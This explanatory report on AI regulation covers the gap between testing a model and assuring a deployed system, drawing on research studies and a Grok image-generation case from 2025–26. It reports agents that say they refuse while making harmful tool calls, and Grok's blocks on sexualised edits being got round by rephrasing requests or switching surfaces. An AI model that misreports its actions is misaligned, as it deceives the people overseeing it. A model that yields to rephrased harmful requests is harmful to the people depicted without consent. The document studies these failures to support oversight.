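# Model evaluation and system assurance in AI regulation: who can verify how a deployed system is configured

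## Models, systems and the settings between them

Model evaluation tests a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. System assurance is broader and uses evidence and argument to show that a particular product built on such a model meets stated requirements. AI regulation needs both because few people outside the companies that build models encounter one on its own. They encounter products such as chatbots, hiring tools and coding assistants, in which companies have added instructions, documents, software tools and filters to the model. Companies can change these additions within hours without changing the model that was tested.

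In a hypothetical case, a bank wants an assistant to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that the bank has charged the same €35 overdraft fee twice, the assistant checks the account and the bank's refund policy, then either refunds the money or passes the case to a member of staff. The bank buys the assistant from a software firm, which accesses a model through a model provider's API (application programming interface, the connection over which one company's software sends requests to another's). In regulatory terms, the software firm is the system provider and the bank is the deployer. A financial regulator wants to know whether the assistant treats customers properly, but so far it has only a report of tests on the model.

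### Where the model ends

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a specification of the calculation that uses them. Training sets the weights, which usually don't change afterwards. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It cannot open an account, keep a record of earlier customers or make a payment, so other software has to do these things.

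*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from research papers, standards and regulations, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms against 43 for "AI model". The paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under its test, something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The weights meet both conditions. The test excludes the system prompt (standing text instructions that a model receives before the user's messages), a database that the system searches while answering (retrieval), and the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is.

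The distinction between model and system can produce odd results. The software firm alters the model if it trains a small add-on to the weights on the bank's old refund letters, but alters only the system if it pastes the same letters into the prompt. Filters are also hard to classify, since some are lists of forbidden words and others are themselves trained models.

Configuration means the settings that, together with the weights, determine how a system behaves. Companies often describe it as part of the model. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering in the product. A regulator who reads "we evaluated the model" therefore has to ask whether the safety filters were on during the evaluation.

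### Same weights, different behaviour

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a position paper from Oxford, write the dependence compactly:

B = f(M, S, C)

In the formula B = f(M, S, C), B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding around the weights, meaning the prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface and tools. C is the context of use, meaning the users, the task and who oversees the work. Serving settings, filters and routing between models fit most naturally under S. Nobody can compute f, and the notation is only for keeping track of what has to stay fixed for a test result to carry over.

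Their argument uses two imagined medical assistants with identical weights. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The model M and the context C are the same in both, yet the assistants behave differently, so behaviour cannot be a function of M alone, and no test of M alone could tell them apart. In practice every tester picks some scaffolding s₀ and some context c₀, even if the scaffolding is an empty prompt. The test then measures f(M, s₀, c₀), whereas the bank's customers get f(M, s₁, c₁). The result transfers only to the extent that the differences between the two set-ups do not affect the behaviour in question.

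For the refund assistant, S changes when the software firm raises the limit on automatic refunds from €50 to €500, or when last year's fee schedule stays in the document index. C changes when the bank opens the assistant to a new group of customers, or reassigns the staff who reviewed its decisions.

Pairs like the medical one are on the market. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers. Each section names the configuration that Anthropic evaluated, because a result for one may not hold for the other. In the same evaluations, Anthropic found that safety text in the system prompt on claude.ai by itself improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

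A criminal court has already had to distinguish a model from the system built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the model they had integrated was inherently capable of producing explicit text. According to Sun and colleagues, the court instead examined the developers' changes to system prompts, their safety settings and the app's design.

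Most measurements of how much S matters concern the harness, the program that assembles the model's prompt, carries out its tool calls, trims the history and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers simulated retail customer service, which is closer to the bank's business. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's average score by up to 0.267, or four tasks in fifteen, though this figure is rough because chance variation between single trials was about two tasks in fifteen.

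Broader comparisons have found that the harness matters far less than the model. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, models differed by up to 27.2 points, while the average effect of each harness stayed within one point either way. Most harness effects were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. However, averages can hide effects in particular pairings of model and harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found real effects of this kind, and their direction changed from model to model, so a harness that helps one model may hinder another.

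All these studies compare general-purpose harnesses by counting solved tasks. None of them tests changes such as a higher refund limit or an outdated fee schedule, which could alter what the bank's customers receive while hardly changing a benchmark score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) seems right to recommend that evaluators test a model in several scaffolds if they want to learn about the model itself, and treat the scaffold as part of what they are measuring if they want to learn about a deployed system.

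### Who holds which setting

The refund assistant's behaviour depends on the weights and on eight groups of settings. A different contract would move some of the entries.

| Item | In the refund assistant | Who sets it | Who can see it | Who can change it without telling the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained language model | Model provider | Model provider; the others see a model name | Model provider |
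| Serving settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, the software and chips that run the model | Model provider, with some options left to the software firm | Each sees its own part | Model provider; software firm |
| Model provider's instructions | Rules that outrank everyone else's | Model provider | Model provider, unless it publishes them | Model provider |
| Software firm's system prompt | "Refund duplicate fees up to €50; pass other cases to staff" | Software firm, from the bank's brief | Software firm; model provider, whose servers receive it; the bank if its contract says so | Software firm |
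| Retrieval index | The bank's refund policy and fee schedule, in searchable passages | Bank supplies documents; software firm builds the index | Bank sees the documents; software firm sees both | Bank (the documents); software firm (the search) |
| Tools and permissions | Reading accounts, issuing refunds, opening a staff case | Software firm connects them; bank grants access | Bank and software firm; model provider sees the tool descriptions it receives | Bank; software firm |
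| Filters | Checks on what goes into the model and what comes out | Model provider and software firm, separately | Each sees its own | Model provider; software firm |
| Memory | Notes from a customer's earlier conversations | Software firm designs it; conversations fill it | Software firm; the bank if it has access | Software firm; the contents also change with use |
| Routing | Rules for which model answers which request | Model provider and software firm | Whoever wrote the rule; a response may name the model | Model provider; software firm |

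The regulator appears nowhere in the table, and neither does the customer.

A system can change while its model name stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given name stay constant, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small visible effects. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records several kinds of change. The name "chat-latest" stood for four successive snapshots between May and August. In February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 answer about 40% faster by reworking the software that runs it, without changing the weights. In March it repaired the component that feeds images into GPT-5.4 and told customers that they did not need to do anything. If the refund assistant ran on that model and accepted photographs of receipts, the repair could have changed some of its decisions, presumably for the better.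 OpenAI announced all these changes, but the bank would have learned of them only if someone at the software firm had read the changelog and told the bank.

Instructions reach the model in layers, which Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call a "prompt stack". The model provider's rules come first, then the application developer's, then the user's. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), the provider tells the model to be a helpful assistant and the deployer's prompt tells it to suggest healthy recipes. The software firm's prompt could therefore match the bank's refund policy perfectly and still be overridden by a provider rule that the firm has never read. Most providers keep their prompts confidential. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collects their reasons, which include protecting proprietary methods, keeping users from working around safety measures,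 and defending against prompt injection, in which hostile text inserts its own instructions. Providers that do publish their prompts publish only some of them. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for the company's own apps, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use versions that Anthropic does not publish, and updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which the software firm uses.

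Filters and routing can change which model answers. Several Claude models come with classifiers that may decline a request, after which the API tries another model if the developer has enabled this. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response includes the name of the model that produced it, but Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, and later turns of the conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic tells users that the checks in its apps also read memory, files and search results, so text that a person never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, which OpenAI has used to move traffic that looked risky from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on evaluations of Claude Fable 5, reports that independent testers using Claude Code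 had to search separate log entries to find the answers that had come from Claude Opus 4.8.

Each party in an AI supply chain generally sees and controls only the components it manages, as Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, a language model writes a response to match, and a passing complaint ends as a formal report. This can happen without any component malfunctioning. Open weights would not help much here, because the surrounding software can stay closed. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) adds that a firm usually knows its direct suppliers but may know little about how those suppliers depend on one another.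 The bank could buy a second filter sold as independent without learning that it runs on the same model as the assistant.

### Tested, running, acceptable

The regulator has three separate things to find out.

A full description of what was tested gives the model, the scaffolding, the context and the date. A tester might accurately report "version 5 of the model, no system prompt, no tools, English questions", but that setup is very different from a refund assistant with access to accounts. Testing of this kind, under fixed inputs and settings that the tester chooses, is model-level evaluation. Testing the assistant itself requires a copy of its surroundings. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), recommends reproducing the production system's tools, filters and memory in an environment sealed off from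 live services.

Even the best test covers only the configuration running on the day of the test. If the software firm rewrites its prompt a week later, the report may no longer describe the assistant. This problem for auditors is called configuration drift.

Deciding whether the running system is acceptable requires a standard from outside the technology, such as consumer law or the bank's own refund policy, and general benchmarks seldom contain one. Singapore AISI points out that where a general model might make up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot can make up a refund policy, and a more autonomous assistant can process the wrong refund or claim an action it never took. The bank's assistant might be running in the exact configuration that the tester examined and still refuse refunds that customers are legally owed. It might also be treating every customer well without anyone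 being able to show that it is the system in the test report. System-level assurance has to cover all three questions, so it draws on change records, access rights and staff procedures as well as test scores.

### Disclosure and verification

Disclosure means that someone says what the configuration is, and verification means that someone else can check it. The software firm discloses its system prompt by sending it to the regulator. The regulator can verify it only if it has some way to compare that text with what the live assistant receives, such as having its own inspector take the prompt from the production server. The model name in an API response and the changelog are also disclosures, though they can feel like checks. Both may be entirely accurate, but they are the model provider's account of its own service.

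Verifying a setting does not establish whether the system is acceptable. Neumann and colleagues point out that governing AI through its prompts assumes that the text reveals what the system is meant to do and that the system will comply with constraints written into it. They reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about what such instructions achieve. A regulator who has confirmed the exact wording of a prompt that tells the assistant to refund duplicate fees still has to find out whether it does so.

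Someone outside the supply chain can test the assistant by posing as a customer. A tester with this black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the configuration. The tester learns how the assistant handled those requests on that day, but little about what will be running next month. Parties inside the chain can verify some things better than others. The bank, for example, can check refunds against its own ledger without relying on the software firm, but it knows nothing about the model's weights beyond the model's name.

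## Experiments that keep the model and change the system

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that model tests cannot identify deployed behaviour unless the scaffolding and context stay fixed. Their two medical assistants use the same model, so no number of tests on that model alone could show which assistant a hospital has bought.

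The logic is sound, but it leaves open how much the system around a model matters in practice, because the paper stipulates that its two imagined assistants behave differently. If system prompts, documents and tools usually had little effect, a model test would still be a good guide to most products. Measuring their effect requires experiments that keep the weights constant and change the rest of the system.

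### What the benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues first checked whether existing benchmarks would detect differences like the one between the two assistants. Two outside coders read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction. These included whether the benchmark measures how a model handles vague requests, and whether the model lets users steer how it reaches an answer, helps them check the answer, and works within realistic company policies and oversight. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

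All 16 benchmarks scored zero on helping users check an answer. Only τ-bench, which simulates customer service under company policies, scored above zero on steering, with a 1. It was also the only benchmark to get full marks for a realistic workflow, so it is the closest of the 16 to the bank's refund assistant. Realistic data did not guarantee a realistic test. Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk with models, covers four aspects at least partly, but Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from that site, covers only one of those four.

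The eight aspects come mainly from research on how people work with computers, and none of them concerns harmful content. A regulator therefore can't use the audit to determine whether a model that refuses a request on a safety benchmark will also refuse it in a product. The coders also didn't run any models, so the audit identifies gaps in measurement but doesn't show that systems fail in those areas.

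### One prompt, three models

For their stress test, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions. Twelve of these left out information that a good answer would need. Each model answered under four system prompts:

- a plain chatbot prompt;
- a prompt to ask for missing details first;
- a prompt to propose a plan and wait for approval;
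- a prompt to state uncertainties and assumptions and suggest ways of checking the answer.

This produced 180 transcripts, which the coders scored without knowing which prompt lay behind each one.

On the vague questions, the checking prompt raised Claude's average score for helping users verify an answer from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama did best with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and fell to 0.50 with the checking prompt. The planning prompt raised Claude's steering score from 0 to 1.50, while Llama scored 0 on steering in all 60 transcripts.

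A model can be expected to state its assumptions when told to. The two failures are more informative, because they mean that a prompt that works with one model may not work after a software firm switches to another. However, each of these averages rests on 12 transcripts, and the coders scored only three of the eight aspects. The "scaffolds" were system prompts in a laboratory, with no live product, tools or real users.

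The paper also proposes that evidence from a lower level, such as a model test, gives only an upper bound for claims about a higher level, such as a deployed product. This cannot be true of scores, because a system can do better than its model as well as worse. Claude, for example, did far better with the checking prompt than with the plain one.

### Adding documents

The refund assistant answers using the bank's own documents. Giving a model documents, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can make it less safe, even if the documents are trusted. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An automatic judge labelled the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the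 share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of that rise. About 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful material, and with those sets Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time. With the harmless 94.7%, it did so 7.9% of the time. Harmful sets therefore contributed about 1.7 percentage points to the overall unsafe rate (0.053 × 31.5), and harmless sets contributed about 7.5 (0.947 × 7.9). In one case, a model turned a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, models did not follow the instruction to use only the documents and added information from their training, which they had not provided when asked the same question without documents.

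However, the models given documents were also told to answer from them, and that instruction may account for some of the effect. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes more carefully. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. Every model was most harmful when the documents included the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the questions correctly without documents and 41.3% with documents that included the answer. Documents that were only on the same topic raised the rate of harmful answers clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly for Phi-4-14B, but not for the other three. Unrelated documents produced the fewest harmful answers, so the longer input can't be the whole explanation. Harmless documents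 therefore seem to make some models less safe, but not all.

Testing models without documents still partly predicted how they would behave with them. An and colleagues conclude that the model that is safest without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time when its documents were harmless. In the later study, Phi-4-14B was the safest model both with and without documents. But Qwen-2.5-7B, the third safest without documents, became the least safe of the five when it was given on-topic documents or the answer. A regulator who used model tests to rank products would often get the order right but sometimes be badly wrong.

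A likelier problem for a bank is a question its documents do not answer, such as one about a fee missing from the schedule. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) kept the models frozen and changed how the search tool handled unanswerable questions. With the ordinary tool, which returned irrelevant passages, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer only 24.4% of the time on average. With a tool that refused the search and explained why, they declined 83.7% of the time, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The change barely affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, whose rate of declining rose from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, but they still declined only 17.3% of the time. A software firm that tested the safeguard on a cheaper model could easily miss how much less it helps with these newer, more capable models.

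### Where a fact about the customer appears

Companies often tell a model something about the customer it is serving. *Position is Power* compared putting that information in the system prompt, which the customer can't see, with putting it in the customer's own message. The experiment covered 50 demographic groups and six commercial models from 2024. Each model described every group to an audience from every other group, and software measured how negative the descriptions were. The bias score was the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of a group across audiences, averaged over all the groups.

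In five of the six models, bias was higher when the information was in the system prompt than in a user message. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.127 for GPT-4o, and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user said the same thing in a message, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

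The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and financial services. Placing the user's demographic group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than placing it in the user message did, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the patients it ranked second and third depending on whether the system prompt or the user message identified the user as Black.

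The two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt introduced the user as a member of the group ("You are talking to ...") and included an instruction to answer in a way true to that identity, whereas the user's message contained only "I am ...". Some of the extra bias may therefore come from the instruction. Either way, an auditor who poses as a customer can type "I am a pensioner", but can't reproduce what happens when the bank's software puts that fact into the system prompt along with an instruction about how to use it.

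### Adding tools

Most safety tests check whether a model's written reply refuses a harmful request. An assistant with access to accounts can also act, and several experiments have examined whether a model that refuses in text also refuses to take the harmful action.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, 2,304 prompts in all. One version was ordinary chat, and the others gave the model tools such as one for making a wire transfer. Their main measure starts from the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and asks what share led to an unsafe tool call in the matched version:

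divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) ÷ (refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools available, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. Llama-3.1-70B refused at nearly the same rate in chat, but it made unsafe calls on only 23% of the requests it had refused. Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, 10%, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

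The matched versions differed in wording because the tool versions named specific tools, and this may account for part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool.

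Larger commercial models show a similar split between words and actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six of them in 17,420 trials with simulated tools, most of them attempts to obtain data that the model should not access. They varied only the last few sentences of the system prompt, which a software firm could change in a minute. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of trials with a neutral prompt, 73% with a safety reminder and 16% with encouragement to use tools freely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 80%, 95% and 74%.

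Claude's lead should be interpreted cautiously because it came mostly from not using the tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of trials. When they did use a tool, the six models stayed within the rules in only 11% to 24% of trials. These low rates partly reflect the scoring, which in most of the test's settings counted any call to a tool that opened sensitive data as forbidden.

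Even with the safety reminder, models made a forbidden call in 219 trials where their written answer refused the request. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, so in some of these trials the model may have made the call first and refused later. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) avoids this problem by looking at single turns. Of the harmful tool calls that models made, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. An inspector who reads the refund assistant's chat logs might therefore see "I can't approve this refund" even though the ledger shows that the refund was paid.

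Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that sits between the model and its tools and blocks forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but less personal data reached their answers, with reductions of 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. The improvement came entirely from a component outside the model, so testing the model alone could not have detected it.

### Small averages, large exceptions

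One large experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), offers some reassurance. Gringras registered most of the design in advance and scored 60,112 responses from six leading models. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In one, the model could work in steps with simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first draft. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results.

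The first two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Much of that drop seems to have occurred because the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the model was working on a different question. Separately, asking the same thing as an open question moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, though the scoring method also changed.

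As in comparisons of harnesses, some models' scores rose while others fell, which these averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that testers have to examine each configuration separately.

The small averages are consistent with the studies of documents and tools, because Gringras's scaffolds searched no outside sources and had no tools that could do harm. Adding a round of self-criticism to a question-answering system seems to change its safety little on average, but connecting the system to documents or accounts, or rewording its instructions about when to act, can change its safety a lot. The refund assistant has documents, accounts and instructions about when to act, so its model's test results are a weak guide to how it handles refunds.

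### Whether safety belongs to the model

In all these experiments, the system changes what the model does. A separate argument is that a model test would be insufficient even if behaviour never changed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email. It may mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input. To be certain that a model would never write a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it writing emails. Similarly, a model has no way to determine whether an essay it is asked to write is homework. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the behaviour B can be identical in the harmless and the harmful case, and only the context C differs.

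Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, for example in email scanners and account monitoring. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from the same gap in the model's knowledge and proposes that only verified users should get answers that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic follows a version of this idea when it relaxes some of its blocks for vetted customers without changing the model's weights.

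Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model, others belong in the system or its surroundings, and blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor are asking where one can find out whether something is safe, while O'Keefe is asking where it makes sense to intervene. A correction to the original essay shows that these questions can have different answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had at first listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their rule, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person depicted has agreed. Yet they accept that many developers reasonably stop their models producing any nudity, because refusing some harmless requests is tolerable there, as it would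 not be for email. O'Keefe is therefore right that it can be sensible to build a restriction into the model even when the harm depends on information the model lacks, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's point about where to find evidence of safety.

Safety engineers have dealt with a similar division for decades. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on a model's general abilities "upstream" and the assessment of a product in its setting "downstream". Their example is a humanoid robot. A single safety verdict on the robot would be of little use, because the risks and safeguards depend on where it works. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off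 the robot's autonomy before they approach.

Engineering standards for cars allow a supplier to analyse a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues find that this is hard in practice even for an electric motor, because the supplier has to consider every way a carmaker might install it. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so an equivalent analysis of a model seems infeasible, except for questions where the use makes little difference.

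### Where a model test is enough

Dangerous capabilities are the main case of this kind. If testers get a model to carry out a complex cyberattack from start to finish, they have shown that it can, and no later change to a system prompt will undo that finding. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to focus on early warning of such capabilities. McDermid and colleagues compare these capabilities to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts through power, fuel and hydraulic lines, which engineers analyse separately because the effects are so far-reaching.

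A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost ten points higher on software problems in one harness than in another, so a model that fails at a dangerous task in the tester's set-up may manage it in a better one. Judgements about what models can do may also date quickly. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information relevant to biological weapons was already on the internet and that the difficult steps lay in the laboratory. That was partly an assessment of what models could do at the time, and only new capability tests can show whether it still holds.

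Two models could also get the same reassuringly low score for different reasons, and a regulator would need to know which applied before relying on the score for any other product. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes limits that developers set through the training data, the weights and guardrails in the surrounding system. A guardrail protects only the products that include it, whereas a model that never learned how to do something will lack that knowledge in every product built on it, unless the product supplies it through further training or documents.

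Model tests can also catch outputs that are objectionable regardless of how they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Finding one such output in a test establishes a problem, but finding none proves less, because the test may have used filters that another product leaves out.

Testing the bare model cannot answer most of the financial regulator's questions about the refund assistant, such as whether it follows the current fee schedule, whether it treats customers alike when their profiles appear in its system prompt, and whether it moves any money after refusing a refund. Answering these questions requires the bank's documents, the software firm's prompt and a working copy of the refund tool.

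## Grok in 2025 and 2026: checking a company's claim that it changed its system

In January 2026, the social network X announced new limits on the image tools in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The only evidence reporters and regulators had was the announcement and how Grok responded when they tried it. Musk controls both companies, so the case lacks the chain of separate suppliers that makes the bank's assistant hard to inspect, but outsiders still could not find out what had changed.

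### One name, several surfaces

In late 2025, people on X found that they could get Grok to alter photographs of real people with short prompts such as "remove her clothes". Grok posted many of the results in public replies, so outsiders could count them. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 images from Grok. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that over half showed people in "minimal attire". Most of those people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

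X tightened its limits twice. On 9 January, users on X began receiving a message from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, while the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot reports that the limit on X stopped free users only when they made the request in a public reply to Grok. They could still use the same editing feature on X's desktop site, or in the mobile app by pressing and holding an image.

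On 14 January, X announced that "technological measures" now prevented the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also said it was geoblocking such images, so that Grok would refuse to generate them for users in places where they are illegal. Grok did refuse a direct request in the UK, which is one of those places. But according to TechSpot's summary of The Verge's findings, The Verge could still use free accounts in the UK to get Grok to undress real women in photographs, often just by rephrasing the request.

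| Where people used Grok | From 9 January | From 14 January | What testers found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies from the Grok account on X | Images for paying subscribers only | Also no edits of real people into revealing clothing, for anyone | Reuters: no longer the same flood of sexualised images |
| Image tools inside X's website and mobile app | Still open to free users | Geoblock where such images are illegal | The Verge: edits still worked in the UK, often after rephrasing |
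| Separate Grok app and website | Still free | Outside the blocks on the Grok account and in X | The Verge: edits still worked with free Grok accounts |

The claim "Grok no longer does this" could be roughly true of the first row in the table but false of the other two. X referred only to "the Grok account" and "Grok in X", but a reader could easily take its statement to cover Grok in general. Subscription checks, location checks and menus are all outside the model, so a test of the model would have missed every difference in the table.

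### Nine reporters and 98 requests

Reuters ran the most systematic public check of X's announcement, and the Irish Examiner published Reuters' account in *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up scenarios in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

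Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. The reporters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time.

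The reporters gave the chatbots the information about consent that, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, a model otherwise lacks. The rivals usually responded with warnings about consent, so a chatbot could clearly act on that information. The reporters could not tell from the test whether the rivals' refusals came from the models or from filters around them.

The results show that sexualised edits of real people were easy to get from the Grok chatbot on those five days, even though X had announced its restrictions at the start of the period. They do not quite show that X's announcement was false, because Reuters found that the public Grok account had largely stopped producing such images, and the published results do not separate the chatbot's app from its website, free accounts from paid ones, or British users from American ones. X had tied its restrictions to several of these distinctions. The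 reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results do not cover how Grok would have handled those requests.

The fall from 82% to 67% may be an improvement, but if Grok's underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, or somewhat more often under a stricter test. The second batch was also smaller, so it was not a full repeat of the first. Reuters had first asked the companies for comment five days before running the second batch, which gave them time to make adjustments.

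The reporters also could not always tell why a request had failed. Of the 24 requests that produced no sexualised image of the person, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok did not respond, gave a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. A failure without an explanation might mean a filter had blocked the request, the model had misread it or a server was busy.

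In the notation B = f(M, S, C), Reuters observed B in two periods but could not infer S from it. xAI might have added a filter that caught some phrasings, changed the system prompt, turned on a safeguard for only some accounts, or changed nothing. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what, if anything, they had changed between the two batches. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

### A published prompt

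xAI had been more forthcoming eight months earlier. In May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things. xAI said that someone had changed the account's system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. This explanation named a setting, and anyone could now read the text that was supposed to be in it.

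Checking that the published text is the text in use is much harder. The obvious method, asking Grok to repeat its instructions, is unreliable. A word-for-word match with the published version is weak evidence, because the model could have found that text on the public web or been trained on it. If the answer differs from the published version, Grok may have made it up.

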